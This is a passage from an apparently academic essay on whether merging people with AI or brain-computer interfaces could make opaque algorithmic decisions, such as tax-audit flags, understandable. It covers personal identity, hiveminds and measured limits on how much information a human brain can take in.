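1. People ought to be able to take part in public decisions because they are individual moral agents, and respect for their agency requires it.
2. Integration either preserves a person in a new form or also joins her to the systems that make the decisions.
3. If it only preserves her, she may understand those systems no better than before.
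4. If it joins her to the systems closely enough for her to understand them, everyone else must join too, and individual agents may not survive.
5. Where no individual agents survive, the reason for wanting people to take part no longer applies.
6. So integration either fails to solve the problem or removes the people for whose sake it needed solving.

Danaher says only that it is "not clear" whether the individual would survive integration, so he challenges its supporters but does not prove them wrong.

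The claim about preservation is right about an exact copy. An uploaded officer with the same memories, concepts and powers of attention would find a score of 91 as puzzling as the original officer did. But a computer might run her mind faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, five minutes would feel like about 83 hours, and she could change entries on the return one at a time to see how the score changed. This would help with systems that people cannot follow because they lack time, but it would not help her hold thousands of interacting factors in mind at once.

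The claim that joining the systems threatens individual agents is weaker. Danaher does not say why everyone would have to join, though the likely reason is that a connected minority would otherwise become the new experts. Even so, a person could be linked to data without being linked to other minds. An officer whose brain received the nation's tax records would learn that the café's card receipts exceeded its declared sales by $15,000, but she would not share the owner's intentions, or his anxiety when he opened her letter. A million people could each have such a link and remain separate individuals, unless the connection also ran between their minds or the system started to form their intentions for them.

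The dilemma between preserving a person and joining her to the system therefore leaves out the possibility that a radically enhanced officer could consider all 4,000 factors and still be one person, with opinions her colleagues don't share. Nobody knows how to enhance someone in this way, but the dilemma does not show that it is impossible.

### Would the officer survive the procedure?

A separate question is whether this officer would be the same person who entered the clinic. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a "Center for Mind Design" in 2045. Customers can buy Human Calculator, which gives them exceptional mathematical ability, and may soon be able to buy Merge, which augments all their mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. Schneider used the same imaginary shop in her book *Artificial You* (2019). According to the Library of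 Congress (2025), its products in that book include a "Hive Mind" for experiencing loved ones' inner thoughts.

In philosophy, a thing's essential properties are those it cannot lose without ceasing to exist. If Merge removed one of a customer's essential properties, she would die and someone more intelligent would take her place. Turner and Schneider set out four theories of what a person is, and each implies different advice for the customer.

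| Theory | What a person is | What it implies about Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | The material of her body and brain | She dies as electronic parts replace her brain |
| Dualism | An immaterial soul or self | She survives only if her soul stays with the altered brain and body |
| Psychological theories | Her memories, beliefs, personality and similar features | She may die if these change too drastically |
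| No-self view | Nothing beyond a bundle of experiences | There was never a self that could survive or die |

Supporters of merging usually prefer a version of the psychological theory in which the mind is like software, so the hardware it runs on doesn't matter. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, with no location in space or time, whereas minds cause things to happen and time passes for them. This objection is incomplete as it stands, because a supporter can answer that a mind is a *running* program, which is a physical process.

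But that answer raises another difficulty on their list, duplication. A clinic could run the officer's program on two machines at once. Both results would remember her childhood, but they would be two people who could come to disagree, so they could not both be her. Running the right program is apparently not enough for someone to survive. Schneider also argues, in an essay for Nautilus, that if microchips cannot support consciousness, a person who replaces the relevant parts of her brain ends her life as a conscious being, and nobody may notice. She told Nautilus that uploading would be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide."

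Since no theory of the person has won general agreement, Turner and Schneider recommend humility. They provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue and to prefer biological ones. This advice counts heavily against uploading or replacing the brain piece by piece, but less against a device that leaves the brain intact and adds a source of information, which is all a link to tax records would need to do.

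Schneider and Danaher also have different worries. If the procedure kills the officer, and a new person wakes with her memories and a full grasp of the tax system, this newcomer can examine the factors behind a score and cancel an audit. She passes the tests of comprehension and participation even though the officer is dead. The officer could instead merge with 99 colleagues so gradually that each stage closely resembles the one before. On a psychological theory, perhaps nobody has died, but nobody is left who can disagree with the other 99.

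### Changed values and gradual change

Agar's own concern about identity lies between these two. In an article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher explains that Agar argues that radical enhancement threatens a person's identity and that she has reason to care about the threat, without trying to prove that enhancement must destroy her identity. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's comparison with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep all their memories but now have the aliens' values.

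This kind of change matters politically even if the person survives it. Suppose an implant lets the officer follow the tax system perfectly but also makes her care only about revenue. She understands every flag and has full power to cancel it, but she never wants to. She would pass both tests. Yet the tax office kept a human involved so that someone would bring ordinary human concerns to the decision, and she no longer has them.

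Agar thinks the threat can sometimes be outweighed. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, a 2014 reply to Danaher, he defends parents who would rather have human than "posthuman" children, but says that people should have posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

Perhaps people could reach the same abilities gradually. *Weak transhumanism* proposes a series of moderate enhancements instead of one radical leap. One risk of the leap is that a radically enhanced person may find her earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, which would split her life in two. Small steps would give her time to keep her old concerns as she changes.

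Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One* (2024), give a reason to think that the speed of a merger matters. They distinguish psychological *connectedness*, direct links such as remembering last year's decisions, from psychological *continuity*, a chain of such links over a longer period. A sudden merger could break the direct links and so amount to the death of an identity, while a gradual one might preserve them. This is encouraging for the officer's survival but settles less about her role in the tax office. Thirty small steps can have the same result as one large one, and what she can understand and decide at work depends on that result.

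### A middle degree of integration

Zohny and Savulescu write about couples who link their brains, but their scale of cases helps with the question of whether some middle degree of integration could avoid Danaher's dilemma. The scale runs from ordinary couples who call and text each other to the "singular duo", two people who have become a single mind. A "harmonized pair" falls in between. The partners pass some thoughts directly to each other and sometimes share emotions, but each keeps a separate identity and can choose what to share.

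The nearest real case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each can report what the other's eyes see, and Krista reacts when Tatiana eats food that Krista dislikes. Two brains can apparently share a great deal and still belong to two people who like different things.

A harmonized pair of officer and tax system would need a connection that carries reasons as well as results. Patients whose surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of the brain show that two systems can share a body without one having access to the other's reasons. In a typical experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe, researchers show a word to the right half of the brain. The left half controls speech, so the patient says that he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out the matching object. Asked why he chose it, he may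 make up a reason. He resembles the officer who no longer noticed her device's signal and convinced herself that the café's repair bill was suspicious.

The officer would also need to keep control. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one partner could be "locked out" while the other decides what the pair does. They imagine a man who stimulates his partner's brain whenever she begins to question the relationship, and she mistakes the resulting warmth for a natural change of feeling. An audit system that could write to an officer's brain might similarly make its flags feel convincing. The officer would need to be able to see what the device was doing, switch it off, and reach a different conclusion.

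Under these conditions, a middle degree of integration looks possible in principle. The officer would have to be able to think consciously about far more than any human now can, while the boundary between her and everyone else stayed roughly where it is. This avoids Danaher's dilemma, but it requires both a radical enhancement and careful limits on the connection. It also doesn't solve the café owner's problem unless he can have the enhancement too, or the officer can explain what she has understood in words he can follow.

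Zohny and Savulescu argue that medical ethics can handle most mergers without new foundations. A doctor who can identify a patient's interests can respect that patient's autonomy, and a fully merged couple can count as one patient. They limit this argument to consenting pairs in clinical care. Tax offices are different because they make demands on people who never agreed to any merger.

### The case for hiveminds

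Participation may not need separate individuals. Danaher explored this idea more sympathetically in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), written with the philosopher Steve Petersen. In the broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members together form an additional agent that matters morally, which might include a close couple or a company. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and no longer have moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen regard the difference as one of degree.

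A group can become more unified in two ways. *Rational unity* means that its members share beliefs, goals and plans, as a good team does. *Phenomenological unity* means that they share experiences, so that one person feels what another touches. A tax office could have a great deal of rational unity without any phenomenological unity.

Danaher and Petersen first argue only that people should admit their present values may be wrong, including the priority they give to individuals, and be willing to consider alternatives. They point out that moral views have changed enormously. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s, for example, would probably have accepted slavery and denied women the legal rights of men. Danaher and Petersen add that the priority given to individuals is fairly recent and partly Western, and that many Buddhists deny there is a self of the usual kind.

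The historical changes they cite are good evidence that moral opinion can be mistaken, but most of them extended individualism rather than moving away from it. Slavery ended, and women gained rights, largely because people came to see that certain individuals had been denied the respect that others received.

Their more ambitious argument is that a hivemind could be desirable, because it could provide four things people already value:

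- Intimacy: partners could get past the mental barriers that now keep even lovers apart.
- Achievement: a unified group could solve problems that are too hard for any individual.
- Impartiality: people who did not see themselves as separate would have less reason to favour themselves.
- Meaning: members could belong to something larger and longer-lasting than one human life.

The point about achievement is the most relevant to opaque decisions, and it counts against using hiveminds to make them comprehensible. Danaher and Petersen borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "distributed comprehension" for scientific papers whose many authors each understand only a part, and they treat this as a sign that solving hard problems already requires a kind of group mind. But a taxpayer who wants to know why the office is investigating her faces the original problem again if nobody in the office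 understands the whole decision.

They also quote Paul Churchland, who imagined linking human brains the way a thick bundle of fibres links the two halves of one brain. He thought people joined like this would understand each other "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally!" The café owner, though, needs a proposition, such as "your card receipts exceed your declared sales", because he can check it and show that it is misleading.

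### Three objections to hiveminds

Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. The first is that people cannot give up individualism. Christine Korsgaard argues that a human body can do only one thing at a time, so any competing wishes within it must be resolved into a single plan. Tim Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike the members of a bee colony.

Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already resembles a hive in some ways, that technology might remove the practical limits Korsgaard and Christie describe, and that some people lack a strong sense of being an individual. They cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who reports experiencing his life as a series of brief selves. This example does not really answer Korsgaard, because someone who feels no connection with the person he was ten years ago still has to decide, with one body, what to do this afternoon.

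Their remaining reply matters more for Danaher's dilemma. It is that a hivemind might itself be a larger individual, and the values that people attach to individuals could transfer to it. If so, deep integration would not abolish participation, because the larger individual could take part. But the demand that coercive decisions be justified arises between agents who may disagree, and a country that became one mind would have nobody to justify its decisions to. If only the tax office became one mind, the café owner would still be outside it, facing a much more powerful official than before.

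The second objection is that when communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual, millions of people suffered. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind, that they used force, and that they may have failed because nobody had the technology to unite people. The last point is less reassuring than they intend, because citizens who could still disagree with a regime provided at least some internal opposition, which such technology could remove.

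The third objection is that perhaps nobody can validly consent to joining a hivemind, just as nobody can validly consent to becoming a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible partly because the slave keeps a sense of being an individual while losing her freedom. If members of a hivemind stay individuals, they should be free to leave. If they do not, joining is closer to voluntary euthanasia, which some people think a person can rationally choose. Danaher and Petersen advise trying moderate forms before doing anything irreversible. Even if their reply succeeds, it justifies only the decision to join and gives the hivemind no authority over people who decline.

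Danaher returned to the subject in *Should we use technology to merge minds?* (2021), an exchange with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes Danaher as strongly defending the hivemind society in that exchange. It attributes to him alone the view that shared experience directly affects how people should judge a collective mind, and leaves that question open. The kind of unity matters because, if shared feeling makes a hivemind valuable, its value has little to do with whether it can explain a tax audit.

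### Collective minds that are opaque to their members

Lyreskog and colleagues think much of this debate relies on concepts that do not fit the technology. Standard accounts of acting together, such as Michael Bratman's, require that each person intends the joint action and that all of them know this. Linked brains may not meet this requirement. In one experiment, three monkeys used brain interfaces to move a marker through three dimensions, with each monkey controlling only two. They solved the task although none of them knew that the others existed.

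Lyreskog and colleagues sort the technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how many directions information flows in. Four kinds result:

- **DigiMinds** are people using ordinary communication tools, such as a group chat.
- **UniMinds** are a few brains with a direct link, mostly running one way.
- **NetMinds** are large numbers of people whose contributions an algorithm combines, without direct stimulation of the brain.
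- **MacroMinds** are many brains with direct links in all directions, and at least one artificial intelligence that organises the traffic.

UniMinds and MacroMinds can be weak, in which case their members only collaborate, or strong, in which case a new entity comes into existence.

A tax office that wanted citizens to take part in its decisions might find a NetMind attractive. Suppose 10,000 volunteers each judge one small feature of a return, and an algorithm weighs their answers and decides whether to open an audit. Every volunteer contributes, but according to Lyreskog and colleagues, the members of such a network will plausibly be unable to understand why it made a particular decision, and the problem gets worse as the network grows and the organising algorithm improves. A volunteer's answer might change the decision without her ever finding out.

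This undermines an assumption on the deep side of Danaher's dilemma, that people might gain comprehension by linking themselves to the systems that make decisions. He asks whether they would still be individuals afterwards. Members of a large collective could lose their independence and understand no more than they did before. A strong MacroMind might understand its own decisions as a single entity, but this is not guaranteed, since individual humans are often wrong about why they decide things.

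Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that if the members of a MacroMind can't be separated again, other people may have to treat it as one large individual. If the members can separate, each might be responsible for effects that she intended or could foresee. Under that rule, the volunteers in an opaque tax network might be responsible for very little, and a wrongly accused taxpayer would have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

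### Enhanced citizens who stay separate

James Hughes, a sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, defends a future in which people become cyborgs but remain citizens. Danaher interviewed him about hiveminds, better citizens and the threat of algocracy for the podcast of Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, Hughes (2018) argues that bureaucracies have always been algorithms of a sort, so automating them mainly removes the officials and the paper. One of his examples is the IRS's use of AI to catch tax cheats. He accepts that automated government must answer to the public and that individual citizens are badly equipped to supervise it. He proposes automating the supervision too, with enhanced people using algorithms to watch the state, inform their debates and combine their decisions.

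Hughes firmly opposes rule by machines. He criticises the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent system could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. Hughes compares this to a Communist Party that claims to know the workers' true interests better than the workers do. The criticism also applies to a hivemind or implant whose designers promise to act on its users' "real" wishes, because citizens take part through the objections they actually make, including mistaken ones.

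His proposal keeps the separate individuals that Danaher's theory of legitimacy requires, but it is less clear how it would help them understand the decisions. An algorithm that supervises the tax system is another system the café owner has to trust, and combining millions of opinions by algorithm could produce the opacity that Lyreskog and colleagues describe. Enhancement would have to provide that understanding, and modest enhancement probably could not.

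Danaher was still ambivalent about the cyborg option three years after his paper on algocracy. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that automation threatens people's well-being partly by making the world more opaque and partly by turning them into "moral patients", who receive benefits but do not bring about change. Becoming cyborgs might slow this loss of agency, but he judges that the practical and ethical risks make it less desirable than it first appears. He prefers a future in which people pursue worthwhile activities in virtual worlds. That future does not help with public decisions, because people who spend their days in virtual worlds can still be subject to them, as in a tax audit.

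His defence of hiveminds a year later is consistent with this. He and Petersen present them as one desirable possibility among many, and ask whether life in a hivemind could be good. In his earlier paper, he asked whether a government has the right to coerce people through decisions they cannot understand. A hivemind could offer its members intimacy and a long life and still have no right to coerce anyone else in this way.

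### Which conclusions depend on which theory

Whether Schneider's warning holds depends on which theory of personal identity is true. If brain-based materialism is true, a tax officer who uploads her mind dies. If a psychological theory is true, she may survive a slow change but not a fast one. Which theory is true also determines whether someone who agrees to join a hivemind is accepting a new way of life or her own death. None of these theories shows whether the resulting decisions would be legitimate.

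Danaher's insistence on comprehension and participation depends on a theory of legitimacy. Someone who judged public decisions only by their results could welcome a tax office whose staff had merged with machines if it caught more evaders and accused fewer honest people, even if no individual remained inside it. The same office would be unacceptable to someone who thinks people may be coerced only for reasons they can assess, whether or not its staff had survived the merger.

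The dilemma assumes that separate agents matter to legitimacy and that deep integration would put an end to them. The second assumption is about how many agents there are at one time. The usual theories of identity do not settle this, because they are concerned with whether one person survives from one time to another. A hivemind might contain one agent or a thousand, probably depending on factors such as whether members can still form their own views, refuse to go along with the rest, and leave.

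Neither kind of theory can settle whether a single, separate person could ever take in enough of an opaque system to understand it. That depends on how much information a brain can receive and how much of it a person can consciously use.

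## Measurements: how much information a brain can take in and send out

Measurements of human performance suggest that a tax officer trying to keep up with the system that flags returns is limited more by the speed of her own thinking than by her connection to the computer. Several well-known advocates of joining people to computers think the connection is the main problem. They argue that people read, type and click much more slowly than AI systems exchange data, and will fall behind unless engineers connect computers to their brains more directly. If they are right, a fast enough implant might let the officer keep up.

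### The bandwidth argument

Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry in a given time. Elon Musk, the founder of the implant company Neuralink, thinks people have too little of it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him explaining that Neuralink's purpose is a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would make people "symbiotic with AI". He complains that communicating through one's fingers is too slow. According to Erler and Müller's summary in *AI as IA* (2025), Musk reasons that AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that it is much less clear how the merging would work.

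In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published in October, Pugnet (2026) calls this "the bandwidth problem". He writes that AI keeps improving but people's ability to "direct, understand, and govern" it does not, and that they are trying to steer it with keyboards and screens. He expects constraining AI from outside to keep it aligned with human wishes for only a few more years. He thinks a second approach will last, which is to couple human values and intentions directly to the machine through brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity for a computer or stimulate the brain on a computer's instructions. He also thinks people have only a short time to set the terms of that coupling.

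Besides a faster connection, Ray Kurzweil wants computers to do part of a person's thinking. He predicts this will happen in the 2030s, when tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. This raises the same difficulty as Danaher's calculator, because a person may receive an answer without understanding how the computers reached it.

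Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also favours a merger, but for a different reason. His 2017 essay *The Merge* does not mention bandwidth. He expects people to build AI smarter than themselves and fears that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks it has already begun, since phones, social media feeds and search engines influence what people do, feel and think through algorithms that no single person still understands. The merger could continue with electrodes in the brain or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. These are Danaher's integrative and non-integrative partnerships, but Altman does not claim that either would make the algorithms easier to understand.

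The bandwidth argument combines two complaints that need separate answers. Musk's remark about fingers concerns what people send to machines, while Pugnet's worry about understanding concerns what they receive. A tax officer needs to send very little. Cancelling an audit takes one click, and a fast typist can enter a 20-word objection in ten seconds, so the speed of her fingers does little to limit her participation. Her comprehension depends on the information she receives and what she can do with it.

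### Merge Labs

Investors are now paying for work on faster connections. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI and Bain Capital. In a blog post that Observer quotes, the company says it wants interfaces that work with the brain at high bandwidth, integrate with advanced AI and are safe enough for anyone to use. The company, which says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", hopes to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and avoid placing implants in brain tissue.

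OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by arguing that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want. OpenAI will help Merge develop scientific foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to use AI that interprets a person's intentions from limited and noisy signals.

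If the interface relies on an AI model to guess what an officer intends from faint signals in her brain, she may be unable to follow how the model reaches its guesses. She would then be supervising one opaque system with another. Neither announcement explains how a faster connection would help people understand an algorithm's reasons, and both companies have a financial interest in people believing they need such a connection.

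### Ten bits per second

Researchers who measure bandwidth count in bits. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answers to 20 such questions can identify one item among about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. In general, identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. A predictable message carries fewer bits because the receiver could have guessed much of it. For example, the final "y" in "Yours sincerely" carries almost no information.

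Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, used this measure to estimate how fast people can act, perceive and think. They ran no new experiments. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains that they searched scientific studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records for activities that someone had timed. One of their examples is an advanced typist who copies a handwritten text at 120 words per minute. That is 2 words per second. They take a word to be 5 characters and use an estimate that each character of English carries about 1 bit, since the language is so predictable. The typist's rate is then:

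2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = **10 bits per second**

The paper counts only variations that change the outcome of the task, so it ignores how hard the typist hits each key, which doesn't affect the text. It supports the estimate of 1 bit per character by noting that expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they cannot predict.

The typist may think faster than her fingers can move. To test this, Zheng and Meister look at a sport in which people inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits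 per second. The Transmitter reports that Zheng doubted the first estimates until she found similarly small numbers for almost every behaviour she examined.

The senses collect far more information. One cone cell, a type of light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times as much as the typist uses.

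Both ends of this comparison are approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to 28–45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39 but listening to English at about 13. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) helps explain why figures for speech differ so much, since researchers get about 39 bits per second if they count the sounds of a language but about 13 if they count its words.

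The figure for the senses also depends on where researchers measure. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, carries at most about 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, which researchers obtained by recording from guinea-pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. Even the lower estimate is about a million times the typist's rate, so these uncertainties do not remove the gap.

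### Why a faster connection might not help

Zheng and Meister think that people overestimate the speed of their own thoughts. A person could do or think any of about 1,000 things in the next second, so a great deal seems to be going on at once, although the person will do only one of them. They call this overestimate the "Musk illusion", and they predict that a brain implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which he could also do by telephone.

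One proposed explanation for why people take in more information than they can use is that the senses work in parallel but deliberate thought does not. The eye processes every part of an image at once, whereas someone at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, and even a chess grandmaster considers possible moves one after another. An implant that delivered more data to the senses would therefore add to the excess.

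Nobody knows why thought is so slow. Zheng and Meister note that a computer model of decision-making needed only 2,000 simulated neurons, and that hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of the brain's surface, but they cannot say why the brain does not run many of them at once. According to Scientific American, they suspect the reason is related to the brain's need to switch between tasks and integrate information. This leaves some room for advocates of integration, because a limit measured in people today does not rule out a future device that could raise it. But the device would have to change how people think as well as how quickly data reaches them, and engineers cannot yet say which part of the brain it should change.

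*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a comment by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), who argue that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They think this control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. An officer who has to understand why the system flagged a return is doing a conscious task, so the objection mostly does not apply to her.

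Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, answers Zheng and Meister on behalf of Paradromics, a company developing a fast brain implant. Even so, he mostly accepts their numbers for the sake of argument and says that supplying the senses with more information is "unlikely to raise our cognitive throughput". But he argues that people care about more than completing tasks. Suppose a player at a carnival throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Choosing the hoop takes one bit, but aiming, throwing and correcting his movements involve much more information and are most of the fun.

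Angle also calculates that describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 updates a second. This is a good reason to build fast implants for people who want to move or see again, but a weaker reason to give them to tax officers, who need to understand a decision and would gain little from a richer experience of it.

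Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open the possibility that people think faster than they act. Existing estimates all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so there could be a faster, unmeasured stream of plans or meanings. Jiang doubts it would be many orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed. For example, brain rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies across mammals, although brain volume increased several thousandfold during their evolution. This evidence is suggestive but does not establish a maximum speed for abstract thought.

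### What devices can read from the brain

A BCI can *read* signals from the brain or *write* signals into it. Most published speeds are for reading. Companies and researchers measured them in different subjects doing different tasks, so the device with the highest speed is not necessarily the most useful.

| Device | Subject | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, worn on the head | People | Pointing at targets on a screen | 0.3–0.5 |
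| Implant that decodes handwriting | Person with paralysis | Imagining writing letters by hand | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes speech | Person with impaired speech | Trying to speak, at up to 62 words per minute | About 5 |
| Neuralink's implant | People with paralysis | Selecting targets or letters on a screen | Roughly 10 |
| Paradromics' Connexus | Sheep | Hearing sequences of tones | Over 200 |

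The handwriting and speech results come from Zheng and Meister's 2024 review. It reports the speech result as 62 words per minute, which is about 5 bits per second if each word carries 5 bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* also tested an ordinary mouse. People using the mouse reached 4.8–6.4 bits per second, more than ten times the speed of the headset.

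Vance's *The Merge*, a report for Life magazine, describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, uses his implant to move a cursor by thought. The table's figure for Neuralink is inferred from a claim by a rival, Paradromics, whose *Think Fast* puts Paradromics' speeds at 10 to 20 times those in Neuralink's clinical trials. The same comparison puts Synchron, whose device sits in a blood vessel, at about 1 bit per second. The best of these human results is close to the speed of Zheng and Meister's typist. That is a remarkable gain for someone who cannot move her hands, but it would not help an officer who can use a keyboard.

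Paradromics' figure measures how much information a computer could recover from sheep's brains about sounds they heard, so it is not an exception to the limit of 10 bits per second. The company's researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and recorded from the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. They had a computer guess the tones from the recordings, then calculated how much information its guesses contained about the tones. The system reached more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The researchers also assigned five tones to each letter, so that a computer could spell out a written passage from the sheep's brain activity.

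The sheep did not choose letters or need to understand them. The experiment shows how much the device can detect when a brain responds to sound, which helps engineers test hardware before giving it to patients. Paradromics presents the test as an engineering benchmark that cannot replace tests with users. It does not show that a person could express thoughts at 200 bits per second, let alone take in an explanation at that speed.

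Jiang generalises this point by separating three quantities: how many signals an interface can record or stimulate, how many different brain states a computer can recognise or produce, and how much the person can use, confirm or express. He thinks that increasing the number of signals can initially increase the other two, because more electrodes reduce errors and can replace damaged pathways in the body, but that the returns then diminish. Detailed recording may be necessary even when the message is short. Angle compares this with a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate.

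The distinction also affects participation. Jiang notes that a powerful device might detect a word someone is considering but has not chosen, an action they are about to cancel, or an emotion they have not noticed. Suppose an officer briefly feels uneasy about cancelling the café owner's audit, then remembers the festival and decides to cancel it anyway. A device that acted on her unease would be quick, but it would pre-empt her judgement. To count as taking part, she has to recognise the decision as hers and confirm it, and extra electrodes cannot remove the time this takes.

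### Writing into the brain

To explain a return to an officer, an implant would need to write information into the officer's brain. Erler and Müller say devices that both read and write are still at the research stage, and the results so far mostly concern simple sensations.

Artificial vision is the clearest example. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells in the eye die but the cells that connect the eye to the brain survive. Several companies placed electrodes in patients' eyes to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a video camera. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that after decades of work every patient remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. A newer device called PRIMA, a light-sensitive chip placed under the retina, has done better. In a trial published by Frank Holz and colleagues in 2025, most of the patients who completed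 the first year could read more letters on an eye chart. Angle describes another possible device, which would produce about 100 tiny flashes in a blind person's field of view. He agrees with Zheng and Meister that a computer that describes the scene aloud is probably more useful for now.

Touch is another sense that devices can partly restore. Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulating the brain to produce sensations of touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Even a few such sensations can help someone hold a cup.

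None of these devices gives its user a statement such as "the café's card receipts exceed its declared sales". A device with enough flashes could spell out that sentence, but the officer would then have to read it, presumably no faster than she reads a screen. An implant would save time only if it let her understand the sentence without reading it. Angle suggests that it may be possible to find places in the brain where a small amount of data produces a rich experience. Even if engineers found them, the experience would not necessarily contain a reason that the officer could state.

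Jiang thinks that stimulation may speed up learning, but he doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would not work unless the activity also fitted that person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts. An officer's grasp of tax law consists partly of facts and concepts, so the piano argument does not show whether a device could write it. But the argument suggests a similar difficulty, because the officer would have to connect a new fact with what she already knows about receipts, deductions and cafés before she could use it.

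### Which patterns a brain can learn

Danaher's most ambitious form of integration would let a person understand the world, in a sense, as the algorithm does. A neural network represents a tax return as a pattern of values across thousands of artificial units. To share that representation, an officer's brain would presumably have to produce or recognise corresponding patterns. Experiments with monkeys give some evidence about how easily a brain can learn new patterns.

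In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) recorded dozens of neurons in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, while monkeys moved a cursor using their brain activity alone. Some neurons tended to become active together, so the monkeys' brains used only a limited range of the possible combinations of activity. The researchers then changed the rule the computer used to translate brain activity into cursor movement. The monkeys generally learned to control the cursor within hours when they could satisfy the new rule with combinations from their usual range, but learned much less when it required combinations outside that range.

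Training can partly overcome this limit. Oby and colleagues found in 2019 that monkeys could learn to produce some new patterns over several days. But in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), another team led by Oby found a limit on the order in which patterns occur. As a monkey moved the cursor between two targets, its brain activity passed through a characteristic sequence of patterns. When tasks required different sequences, including the usual one in reverse, the monkeys could not produce them.

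These experiments involved small groups of neurons, cursor movements and days of training at most. People spend years learning abstract subjects such as mathematics, and nobody knows whether the same limits apply there. Still, the results make it unlikely that an officer could simply adopt whatever patterns a tax algorithm used. It would be easier to translate the algorithm's patterns into ones her brain already uses. That would require working out which familiar ideas correspond to the network's thousands of values, which an engineer would also have to do to explain the network on a screen.

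### Ten thousand explanations

The tax case gives a rough idea of how much time a faster connection could save. Suppose the system can explain each flag faithfully in 300 words. At 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, each explanation contains about 1,500 bits. An officer who takes in 10 bits per second needs 150 seconds for each explanation, or about 417 hours for the 10,000 returns flagged in a day. At 200 bits per second, each explanation would take 7.5 seconds, and all 10,000 would take about 21 hours.

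The higher speed is hypothetical. Paradromics obtained it by reading from a sheep's brain, and nobody has written an explanation into a person's brain at any speed. The lower speed may be too low, because Zheng and Meister give a faster range for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites an average non-fiction reading speed of 238 words per minute.

| Speed at which officers take in the text | Time per explanation | Time for 10,000 |
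|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second | 150 seconds | 417 hours |
| 238 words per minute | 76 seconds | 210 hours |
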